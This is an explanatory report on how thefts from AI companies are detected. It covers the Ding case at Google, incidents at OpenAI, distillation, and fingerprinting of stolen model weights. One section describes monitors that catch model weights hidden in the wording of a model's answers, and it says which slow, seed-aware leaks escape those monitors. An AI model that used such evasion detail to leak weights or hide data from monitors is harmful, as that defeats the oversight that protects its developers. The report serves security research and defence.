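These three cases belong in an estimate of how quickly the FBI notices people who try to sell secrets. They are little help in estimating how long a successful theft stays hidden, because no foreign government is known to have received secrets in any of them. For successful thefts, an estimated delay of seven years is more likely to be too low than too high.

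## How thefts from AI companies have come to light

Thefts from AI companies are so recent that any that took as long to come to light as Melita Norwood's spying would still be hidden. Three incidents at two companies are fairly well documented. None is known to have involved model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model.

| Incident | What was taken | First theft | How it came to light | Detection lag | Public |
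|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding at Google | Over 1,000 files on AI chips and data centres | May 2022 | Outside tip, then a search of the company's logs | 19 months | March 2024 |
| Intrusion at OpenAI | Staff messages about AI designs | Early 2023 | Not public | A few months at most | July 2024 |
| Recorder at OpenAI | Possibly conversations | September 2026 | The company found the device | About two days | October 2026 |

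### Linwei Ding's uploads

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where it trains and runs its AI models. His job gave him access to confidential documents about the chips in those data centres, including Google's own design, the TPU. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages.

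Ding pasted text and screenshots from the original documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those instead of the originals. Google's software for flagging suspicious transfers relied on details such as a document's author and the internal folder it came from. A member of Google's security team testified at Ding's trial, which The Wire China covered, that pasting removed these details.

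The volume of traffic also hid Ding's uploads. Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day. At that rate, it would have recorded about two billion while he was copying, and his 1,255 uploads would have been roughly one in every 1.7 million events.

### What alerted Google

On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected that he was about to change jobs and recruit colleagues.

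Bradley Fuller, an investigator, questioned Ding by video on 8 December. Ding said that he wanted the files as a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted all the confidential material in his possession, and Fuller closed the case. Ding did not mention the earlier uploads or that he was running a start-up in China.

The affidavit was almost useless as evidence, because a thief who wanted the questions to stop would have been about as likely to sign it as an honest employee who had broken a rule. Google could have checked his story against its own logs, but nobody searched them for older uploads.

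Fuller also did not know that Ding was in China. An intern had been scanning Ding's badge at the office in California to make it look as though he was there. The U.S. Department of Justice describes a Google system meant to catch such deception by producing an "Impossible Location Signal" when an employee's badge and network address were in different places. The company failed to flag the mismatch, according to The Wire China.

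Around 29 December, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing five weeks earlier. The tipster's identity is not public. Google suspended Ding's access, locked his laptop and searched his network activity history, which revealed the uploads going back to May 2022. Staff also checked video from the building's entrance and saw the intern scanning Ding's badge.

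Ding had already resigned and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

The detection lag was therefore just over 19 months. Google had the evidence in its logs from the first day, as Los Alamos had with Wen Ho Lee's transfers. *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, a report in *The Next Web*, credits Google with detecting the theft. That is true of the 66 files, but the other thousand came to light only through a stranger's tip.

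The logs were a poor way to raise suspicion but very useful for confirming it, because investigators who already had a name and a reason to look needed to examine only one person's uploads instead of two billion events.

Ding also did much to expose himself. He told investors that his company could replicate and improve Google's computing platform, and the conference's organisers published his biography online the next day. A thief who kept quiet might well have left the country before anyone searched the logs, so 19 months is a poor guide to how long a more careful theft would stay hidden.

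### The verdict and what it left open

On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government.

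Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's economic espionage convictions on 20 August but let the trade secret convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's finding that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were connected with the government. Ding had finished the uploads by spring 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October.

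Prosecutors could point to Ding's later download of the files to his own computer in December 2023, but Chhabria doubted that they had presented it to the jury as a theft.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The judge also ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network.

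The logs recorded what Ding had copied, but not whether anyone else had received it. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the trade secrets, or even opened his notes after uploading them. His lawyers said he had kept the notes to remember his own work. That explanation fits poorly with his sales pitch in Beijing, though he could have advertised what he knew without handing over any documents.

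It is also unclear how much the files would have helped a rival. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or even part of it, from the 105 documents that prosecutors called trade secrets. The jury found that Ding had stolen trade secrets, but the verdict doesn't show how many months of work they would have saved a rival.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

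In July 2024 *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of the company's AI technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. According to the newspaper's sources, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

Executives told the staff about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023, so the company found out within a few months at most. How it found out is not public. The company did not inform the FBI, and it did not disclose the intrusion publicly because nobody had stolen information about customers or partners. The executives also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

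The company may have been right about the hacker, but outsiders cannot check its evidence. "No known ties" is also weak evidence so soon after an intrusion, since a foreign service would try to make its hacker look like a private individual. The FBI could have compared the break-in with others it was investigating, which the company could not do alone.

The public learned of the theft about 15 months after the staff did, and then only through a newspaper.

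### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder in a conference room at its San Francisco offices. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company, planted it around 28 September, about two days before it was found.

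The room had no camera. Video from elsewhere in the offices showed Alfozan near it about six times in September, although he was not authorized to use the room. OpenAI then installed a camera inside, which filmed him entering on 5 October and looking behind the television.

Security staff also searched a bag he had left in a printer room that day. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that they found his wallet and a second, similar recorder. When he collected the bag, he complained that cash, a credit card and two earphones were missing, but did not mention the recorder.

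Prosecutors also cite questions that someone asked a chatbot from an account associated with his wife. Some included the recorder's MAC address, which identifies a particular device on a network. If the prosecutors are right, this is strong evidence about who was involved, because very few people could have known that address. The visits to the corridor are much weaker evidence, since other employees presumably walked past the room too.

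The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one charge of intercepting oral communications, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). The offence covers attempts, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) states, so prosecutors need not prove that he recorded anything useful. They may be unable to prove it, because the recorder's memory card was encrypted and OpenAI's security team could not examine its contents.

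Alfozan's lawyer says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrongly assuming the investigation was over. *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. His trial is due to start on 20 January, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026).

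OpenAI said on 13 October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement came only two weeks after OpenAI found the recorder, and Google had accepted Ding's explanation three weeks before it discovered his other uploads. But OpenAI was already working with the FBI and had much more reason to search thoroughly, so its statement deserves more weight than Ding's affidavit did.

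The case moved quickly because there was a device behind the television to find. An employee who heard the same discussions by attending them would have left no such device.

AI companies recruited counterintelligence staff in 2026. They could help in cases like Ding's, where a security investigator treated a suspicious upload as a sign that Ding was changing jobs. An investigator trained to look for spies might have asked where Ding was calling from.

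### Distillation

A rival can also learn from a model without stealing its weights or any other file. In distillation, a developer asks another company's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model will not be an exact copy, but it may acquire some of the same abilities at much lower cost.

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that AI companies based in China were extracting capabilities from leading American models. The warning named six Chinese firms, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has described distillation involving 28.8 million queries from nearly 25,000 accounts.

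All of those queries reached the company's own computers, so the company had evidence from the start, but it is hard to tell a distiller from a customer. Anthropic's figures average about 1,150 queries per account, which a business using the model in its own software could easily send in a day, so a single account would look unremarkable. Investigators have to look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or thousands of nearly identical questions.

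Anthropic can count its own traffic, so there is little reason to doubt the number of queries. It is harder to establish who was behind the accounts, because a developer can use false names or buy access through a reseller. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, and outsiders lack the account records needed to check its conclusions.

Similarities between two models are weaker evidence of theft. The internet contains a lot of text generated by American models, and a Chinese developer training on web pages would pick some of it up by accident. American analysts had a comparable problem with China's small warheads, which could resemble the W-88 without being copies of it.

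A company that sees only its own accounts may also miss a campaign spread across several competitors. According to The Next Web, the White House has promised to share intelligence about distillation with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Whether anyone has stolen unreleased weights

Nobody has publicly reported the theft of a leading company's model weights from its own systems. The closest cases involve files that companies had already given to outsiders. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 an older model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early-access customer.

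Both leaks came to light because someone published the files. A government or rival company that stole a model would have good reason to keep its copy private.

The absence of other reports is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because the public would hear of one only if the company noticed it and then disclosed it or somebody leaked the news. Suppose that detection is as slow as in the nuclear cases, where the median lag was about seven years. If discovery is equally likely in every year, a company would have about a one in four chance of noticing a theft within three years. Suppose also that there is an even chance that the news then becomes public. The probability of hearing nothing for three years after a theft would be:

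1 − (0.25 × 0.5) = 0.875

If no theft occurred, there would almost certainly be no report of one, so the absence of a report is about 0.88 times as likely after a theft as without one. Someone who put the chance that a particular model was stolen three years ago at 50 per cent should therefore lower it only to about 47 per cent if no theft has been reported.

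## Whether a stolen AI model would be noticed

Each route that exposed nuclear spies has a rough equivalent for model weights:

| Nuclear route | Equivalent for a stolen model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Searches of computer records | Logs of data leaving the company | Somebody has to read them before they expire |
| A rival's nuclear tests | A rival's product that resembles the model | The thief may never release one |
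| Decrypted telegrams | Intercepted messages about the theft | A government may not want to reveal that it can read them |
| Defectors and archives | Someone who leaves the thief's organisation | Nobody can predict when this will happen |
| A walk-in's document | A piece of the stolen file | Someone has to bring it out |

The only evidence of a theft that a company controls is its own logs. Otherwise, detection depends on what the thief does with the model, or on what a government or an informant learns.

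### Watching the file leave

The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) points out that the largest models take up terabytes of storage, which makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. A one-terabyte file is more than 1,200 times the size of the weapon codes that Wen Ho Lee copied.

A company can watch for large transfers and cap the amount of data its servers send out. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to remove a terabyte, which gives the company's other defences time to work. RAND also noted that most work with a model does not require reading the whole file, so staff can use software that runs the model without letting them copy it. Transfers of the complete weights should then be rare, so an alert about one would deserve much more attention than the alerts at Los Alamos, where about 180 users a week exceeded the monitoring program's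 limits.

A company that sells access to a model has to send the model's answers to customers. An attacker who controlled one of the company's servers could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to catch such leaks or slow them down.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible token, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second computer with the same model, question and seed should therefore make the same choice. The company running the model logs the questions, answers and seeds, and a separate, trusted server repeats a random sample of the work. If the trusted server picks a different token from the one the customer received,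 somebody may have tampered with the answer.

Tokens can also differ for an innocent reason. Processors round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, and this occasionally changes which token scores highest. In the experiments, about 2 per cent of tokens could vary in this way. The check therefore flags only tokens that rounding is unlikely to explain, so an attacker can hide very little.

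Rinberg and colleagues distinguish fast, intermediate and slow leaks. A fast leak is over before anyone can intervene. An intermediate leak lasts days or weeks, so security staff have a chance to stop it. A slow leak takes months or years, and by then the model may no longer be worth stealing. The check is meant to force attackers to leak the model slowly.

On a model with 30 billion weights, the check limited undetected leaks to less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the traffic. If a company sends out about a terabyte of text a day, an attacker could steal a one-terabyte model in a day without the check, but would need more than 200 days to steal it undetected with the check in place. The 0.5 per cent figure is a calculated upper limit for any attacker, so a real leak would probably be slower still.

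The trusted server would have to repeat only a small part of the work. A terabyte of text is about 500 million messages of two kilobytes each. If 1 per cent of them carried hidden data, checking one message in 5,000 would catch about 1,000 messages with hidden data a day.

False alarms are a bigger problem. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1 per cent in its summary and as 0.01 per cent in its introduction. Even at the lower rate, 250 honest answers of 300 tokens each would produce seven or eight false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, used the check as a simple alarm that sounded at the first highly suspicious token, and it sounded in almost every run of 250 honest answers. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how a company should combine its suspicions about individual tokens, so this tested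 the crudest method.

The 2026 paper describes a better method, similar to multiplying likelihood ratios. The monitor starts with a score of 1. A mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain raises the score, and an answer without such a mismatch can lower it. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. The chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long it runs, provided that honest traffic still resembles the traffic used to set it up.

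In tests on four models, the monitor always caught an attacker who did not know the seeds, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seeds and leaked slowly could be harder to catch. On one model, the monitor missed every such leak within 250 answers. A large service sends 250 answers in well under a second, so monitoring for longer might catch some of these leaks. The leaks that usually escaped carried less than 0.05 bits per token. At that rate, and with about four characters to a token, a service sending a terabyte of text a day would take nearly two years to leak a one-terabyte model, but it could still leak a password quickly.

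Both methods assume that the attacker has not corrupted the trusted server or the logs. They also cover only the model's answers, so they would not catch someone who stole a storage device or uploaded the weights from an employee's laptop.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

The best current figures on break-ins come from the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers cases that Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, investigated in 2025. Intruders went unnoticed in the victim's network for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders a hidden way back in, the average was 393 days. Intruders install it on network equipment that cannot run the usual security software (Kutscher, *M-Trends 2026*, 2026).

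Even 122 days is only about a twentieth of the seven-year median for the nuclear cases. But Mandiant, like the historians of nuclear spying, can count only cases that somebody found. It also measures from the break-in, which may come well before any theft.

A company could discover that a foreign intelligence service had been in its network and still never learn whether it took the model's weights. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so if one of them discovered an intrusion after 393 days, it would have lost the records of the first ten months. Mandiant has also seen intruders delete logs.

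### Whether logs make theft easier to notice

AI companies would probably notice a theft sooner than weapons laboratories did. Klaus Fuchs could carry what he knew out of Los Alamos in his head, but a model file of around a terabyte is too large to memorise. The thief has to copy it through machines that can record the transfer, and investigators can search those records later without relying on anyone's memory.

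Logs can provide evidence of a theft almost immediately, but they do not shorten the time it takes someone to act on it. Los Alamos had records of Lee's transfers for more than five years before anyone used them, and Google had records of Linwei Ding's uploads for 19 months.

However, the reply is weaker for weights than for documents. Ding's uploads were hard to find because employees upload files all day. If a company allows the full weights to move only rarely and through a few monitored connections, a person can review every transfer. The logs then give the company an advantage over a weapons laboratory, but only while the file is leaving, because they don't record what happens to the copy afterwards.

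### Recognising a stolen model

If the thief releases a product, the victim can compare it with its own. Similar ability is weak evidence of theft, because a competent rival would be trying to build a model that good anyway. China's small warheads were weak evidence for the same reason.

Matching weights are much stronger evidence. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two developers who work separately end up with different weights even if they use the same text. If a thief trains a stolen model further, much of the original pattern remains.

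Researchers look for this pattern with "fingerprints", measurements of the weights or of the model's internal activity that survive further training. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compared five methods, including their own, MDIR. The hit rates below are for a setting at which each method wrongly matches 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. The last two columns follow from them:

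| Method | Related models it recognises | Likelihood ratio of a match | Likelihood ratio of no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 37.4% | 37 | 0.63 |
| REEF | 63.4% | 63 | 0.37 |
| HuRef | 94.3% | 94 | 0.06 |
| PDF | 99.2% | 99 | 0.01 |
| MDIR | 100% | 100 | 0 |

A match from even the weakest method would raise a suspicion from 20 per cent to about 90 per cent. Only the better methods can do much to clear a suspect. MDIR's perfect score comes from a limited set of test models, so the method could still miss.

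A false-match rate of 1 per cent is tolerable when a company already has a suspect, but too high when it is searching for one. The website Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million collections of model files, so comparing a model with all of them would produce about 29,000 false matches.

In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make, and their tool gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear. It found the right parent for all 13 derived models in their test and made no false matches in 107 difficult comparisons. That is a good result, but a tool that made false matches in nearly 3 per cent of such comparisons would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of making none in 107.

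An accuser could also fake a match. *SELF* (2025) shows that someone can manipulate one of the established fingerprints to make two unrelated models look alike, without changing either model. A company that announces a match should therefore let an independent party repeat the test.

### Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro model from Qwen2.5-14B, a model by Alibaba, another Chinese company. Alibaba had already published Qwen's weights, so Huawei would not have needed to steal them. But the dispute shows how people react to the kind of evidence a victim of theft might produce.

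*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely the weights varied in each layer of Pangu and Qwen. Plotted layer by layer, these measurements form curves. The two models' curves had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 would mean identical shapes. Most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

Huawei's research laboratory denied the accusation on 5 July and said it had developed and trained Pangu independently, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The accusers also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's published code that named the Qwen team, zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost. Huawei replied that it followed the rules of open-source licences. The notice adds little to the case, because a developer can legally reuse open-source code without copying the model's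 weights. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news, mentions that a former employee also claimed Pangu reused parts of Qwen.

The score of 0.927 means little without the scores of unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued over the number for days until somebody provided those scores. The paper compared only twelve models, which make 66 pairs. Even if no unrelated pair scored as high as 0.927, the true rate of such scores among unrelated pairs could still be about 1 in 20. That would give a likelihood ratio of about 20, enough to raise the probability of copying from 20 per cent to 83 per cent.

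Zhang and Goldstein's comparison, which calls the HonestAGI method PDF, suggests a higher figure. If 0.927 counts as a match, PDF's ratio of 99 would raise the same suspicion to 96 per cent. Both calculations assume that the accusers did not search through many pairs and publish the most striking one.

The fingerprint is therefore substantial evidence that the two models share an origin, but nobody has settled the question. The group's paper is still available, but the online repository with its analysis went offline, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat the calculations.

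### When only the answers are visible

Most fingerprints require the weights of both models. A thief can sell access to a stolen model over the internet while keeping its weights private, so outsiders see only its answers. Zhang and Goldstein note that unrelated models often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions. *DistDNA* (2026), which identifies models from their answers, warns that similar answers are not enough to support a claim that weights were copied.

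A rare ability shared by two models is stronger evidence of copying. In 2024 developers showed that the model Llama3-V was largely a copy of the Chinese model MiniCPM. Part of the evidence was that both could read certain ancient inscriptions on oracle bones, a skill that few developers would think to teach. The copied error in the Chinese document about the W-88 was the same kind of evidence.

Distillation is harder to prove. The new model has its own weights, so Bin Adil and Aamir's tool cannot detect it. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that compares how the two models behave, using the suspected copy's weights and ordinary access to the original. The method improved detection accuracy over the best earlier methods by 60 and 71 per cent on two standard image datasets, and by 20 per cent for models that generate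 images from text. These gains do not show how often the method wrongly identifies a model as distilled. The tests covered only image models, while the current disputes between American and Chinese companies are mainly about language models.

### What a government could find out

If the thief never releases anything, the victim's best chance of learning about the theft may be a government intelligence agency, which might intercept messages about the stolen model or recruit somebody who works with it.

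An informant could help most by bringing a piece of the file. The Chinese document about the W-88 contained a few measurements, and experts argued for years about how much more China had. Fifty consecutive weights from an unreleased model would leave much less to argue about. If each weight had even a 1 in 100 chance of matching by accident, the chance of all 50 matching would be 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. The match would prove that the file had leaked, but not who had taken it.

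The agency would then have to decide what to tell the company. It could pass on a name, an account or a date without revealing how it knew. The stranger who alerted Google to Ding's start-up gave Google a name, and that was enough for it to find the uploads in its logs.

Such details can identify the source. If only five people at the rival laboratory know when the theft took place, a warning that mentions the date puts all five under suspicion. A vaguer warning would be safer for the source but would give the company less to search for. The company's response can also expose the source, because a thief whose account suddenly stops working may guess that somebody talked. The FBI faced a similar problem with Oscar Seborer and used a relative's letter to explain its questions. A company could disguise its response as a security check of all staff.

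Outsiders often alert the victims of ordinary computer break-ins, as they did in 34 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Organisations found the evidence themselves in 52 per cent, and the attackers announced themselves in the other 14 per cent, as extortionists usually do. The figures don't show how many of the outsiders were governments, or how many warnings arrived too late.

### After the theft

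A stolen model can be useful much sooner than a stolen bomb design. Even with a detailed plan, Soviet scientists took almost four years to build reactors, make plutonium and test their copy of the American bomb. A thief with a model's weights needs only suitable computers and knowledge of the model's structure. RAND thought the thief might work out the structure from the weights. In 2024, RAND estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

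Radioactive dust revealed the Soviet test, but a stolen model running in a private data centre produces no comparable signal. A state could use it to write software, look for weaknesses in other countries' computers or train its own models, and outsiders would see at most the results. The thief could also remove the model's safeguards, and the owner could neither monitor the copy nor switch it off.

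Models also lose their value faster than warheads. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites estimates that the best freely downloadable models are 6 to 12 months behind the best models overall. A thief's advantage over people who download a model would therefore last about a year at most. If the theft took as long to discover as the median nuclear case, the victim would learn of it about six years after equally good models had become free to download.

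A company that noticed the theft after 122 days, the median for espionage intrusions, would still have given the thief about four months to use the model. Late discovery could expose a spy who was still taking files or explain how a rival had caught up, but it could not undo anything the thief had already done with the model.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

RAND's 2024 report shaped much of the early discussion of how to protect weights. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 methods of attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers a company should be able to stop. A company at level 1 should be able to stop amateurs with up to $1,000 and a few days to spend. At level 5, it should be able to stop most of the highest-priority operations of the strongest states,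 which might involve 1,000 people and $1 billion. The levels are a guide to how hard the weights would be to steal, but they don't measure how soon a company would notice a successful theft.

RAND's current work extends the levels to the techniques developers use to build better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) lists 44 methods of attack, six of them new. The security and AI experts consulted for the paper were most worried about people, including employees who give away a secret in casual conversation. Some of the most valuable techniques take only a few sentences to explain, so a limit on outgoing data would not keep them from leaking, and a conversation would not be logged.

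These secrets have more in common with warhead designs than model weights do:

| | Warhead design | Model weights | AI technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A few measurements to full blueprints | Up to terabytes | Sometimes a few sentences |
| What the thief still needs | Nuclear material, factories and usually tests | Computers to run the model | Computers, data and skilled researchers |
| Outward sign of use | A nuclear test | None, if used privately | Perhaps an unexpectedly good model |
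| How long it stays valuable | Decades | About a year | Weeks to years |

A rival may also discover the same technique independently. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (Ho et al., 2024) reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. With so many people looking for improvements, a rival's sudden progress is poor evidence that it stole one. Investigators would have to judge whether the rival could have made the advance alone, the same question that divided the experts on China's warheads.

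A "canary trap", one of the measures listed for level 4, would produce better evidence. A company plants false details in its documents and gives each group of readers a different one. If a detail turns up at a rival, the company learns that there was a leak and which group had that version. The copied error in the W-88 papers worked like this by accident, but every copy contained it, so it could not show which copy had leaked. A canary trap works only if the planted detail reappears somewhere the company can see it.
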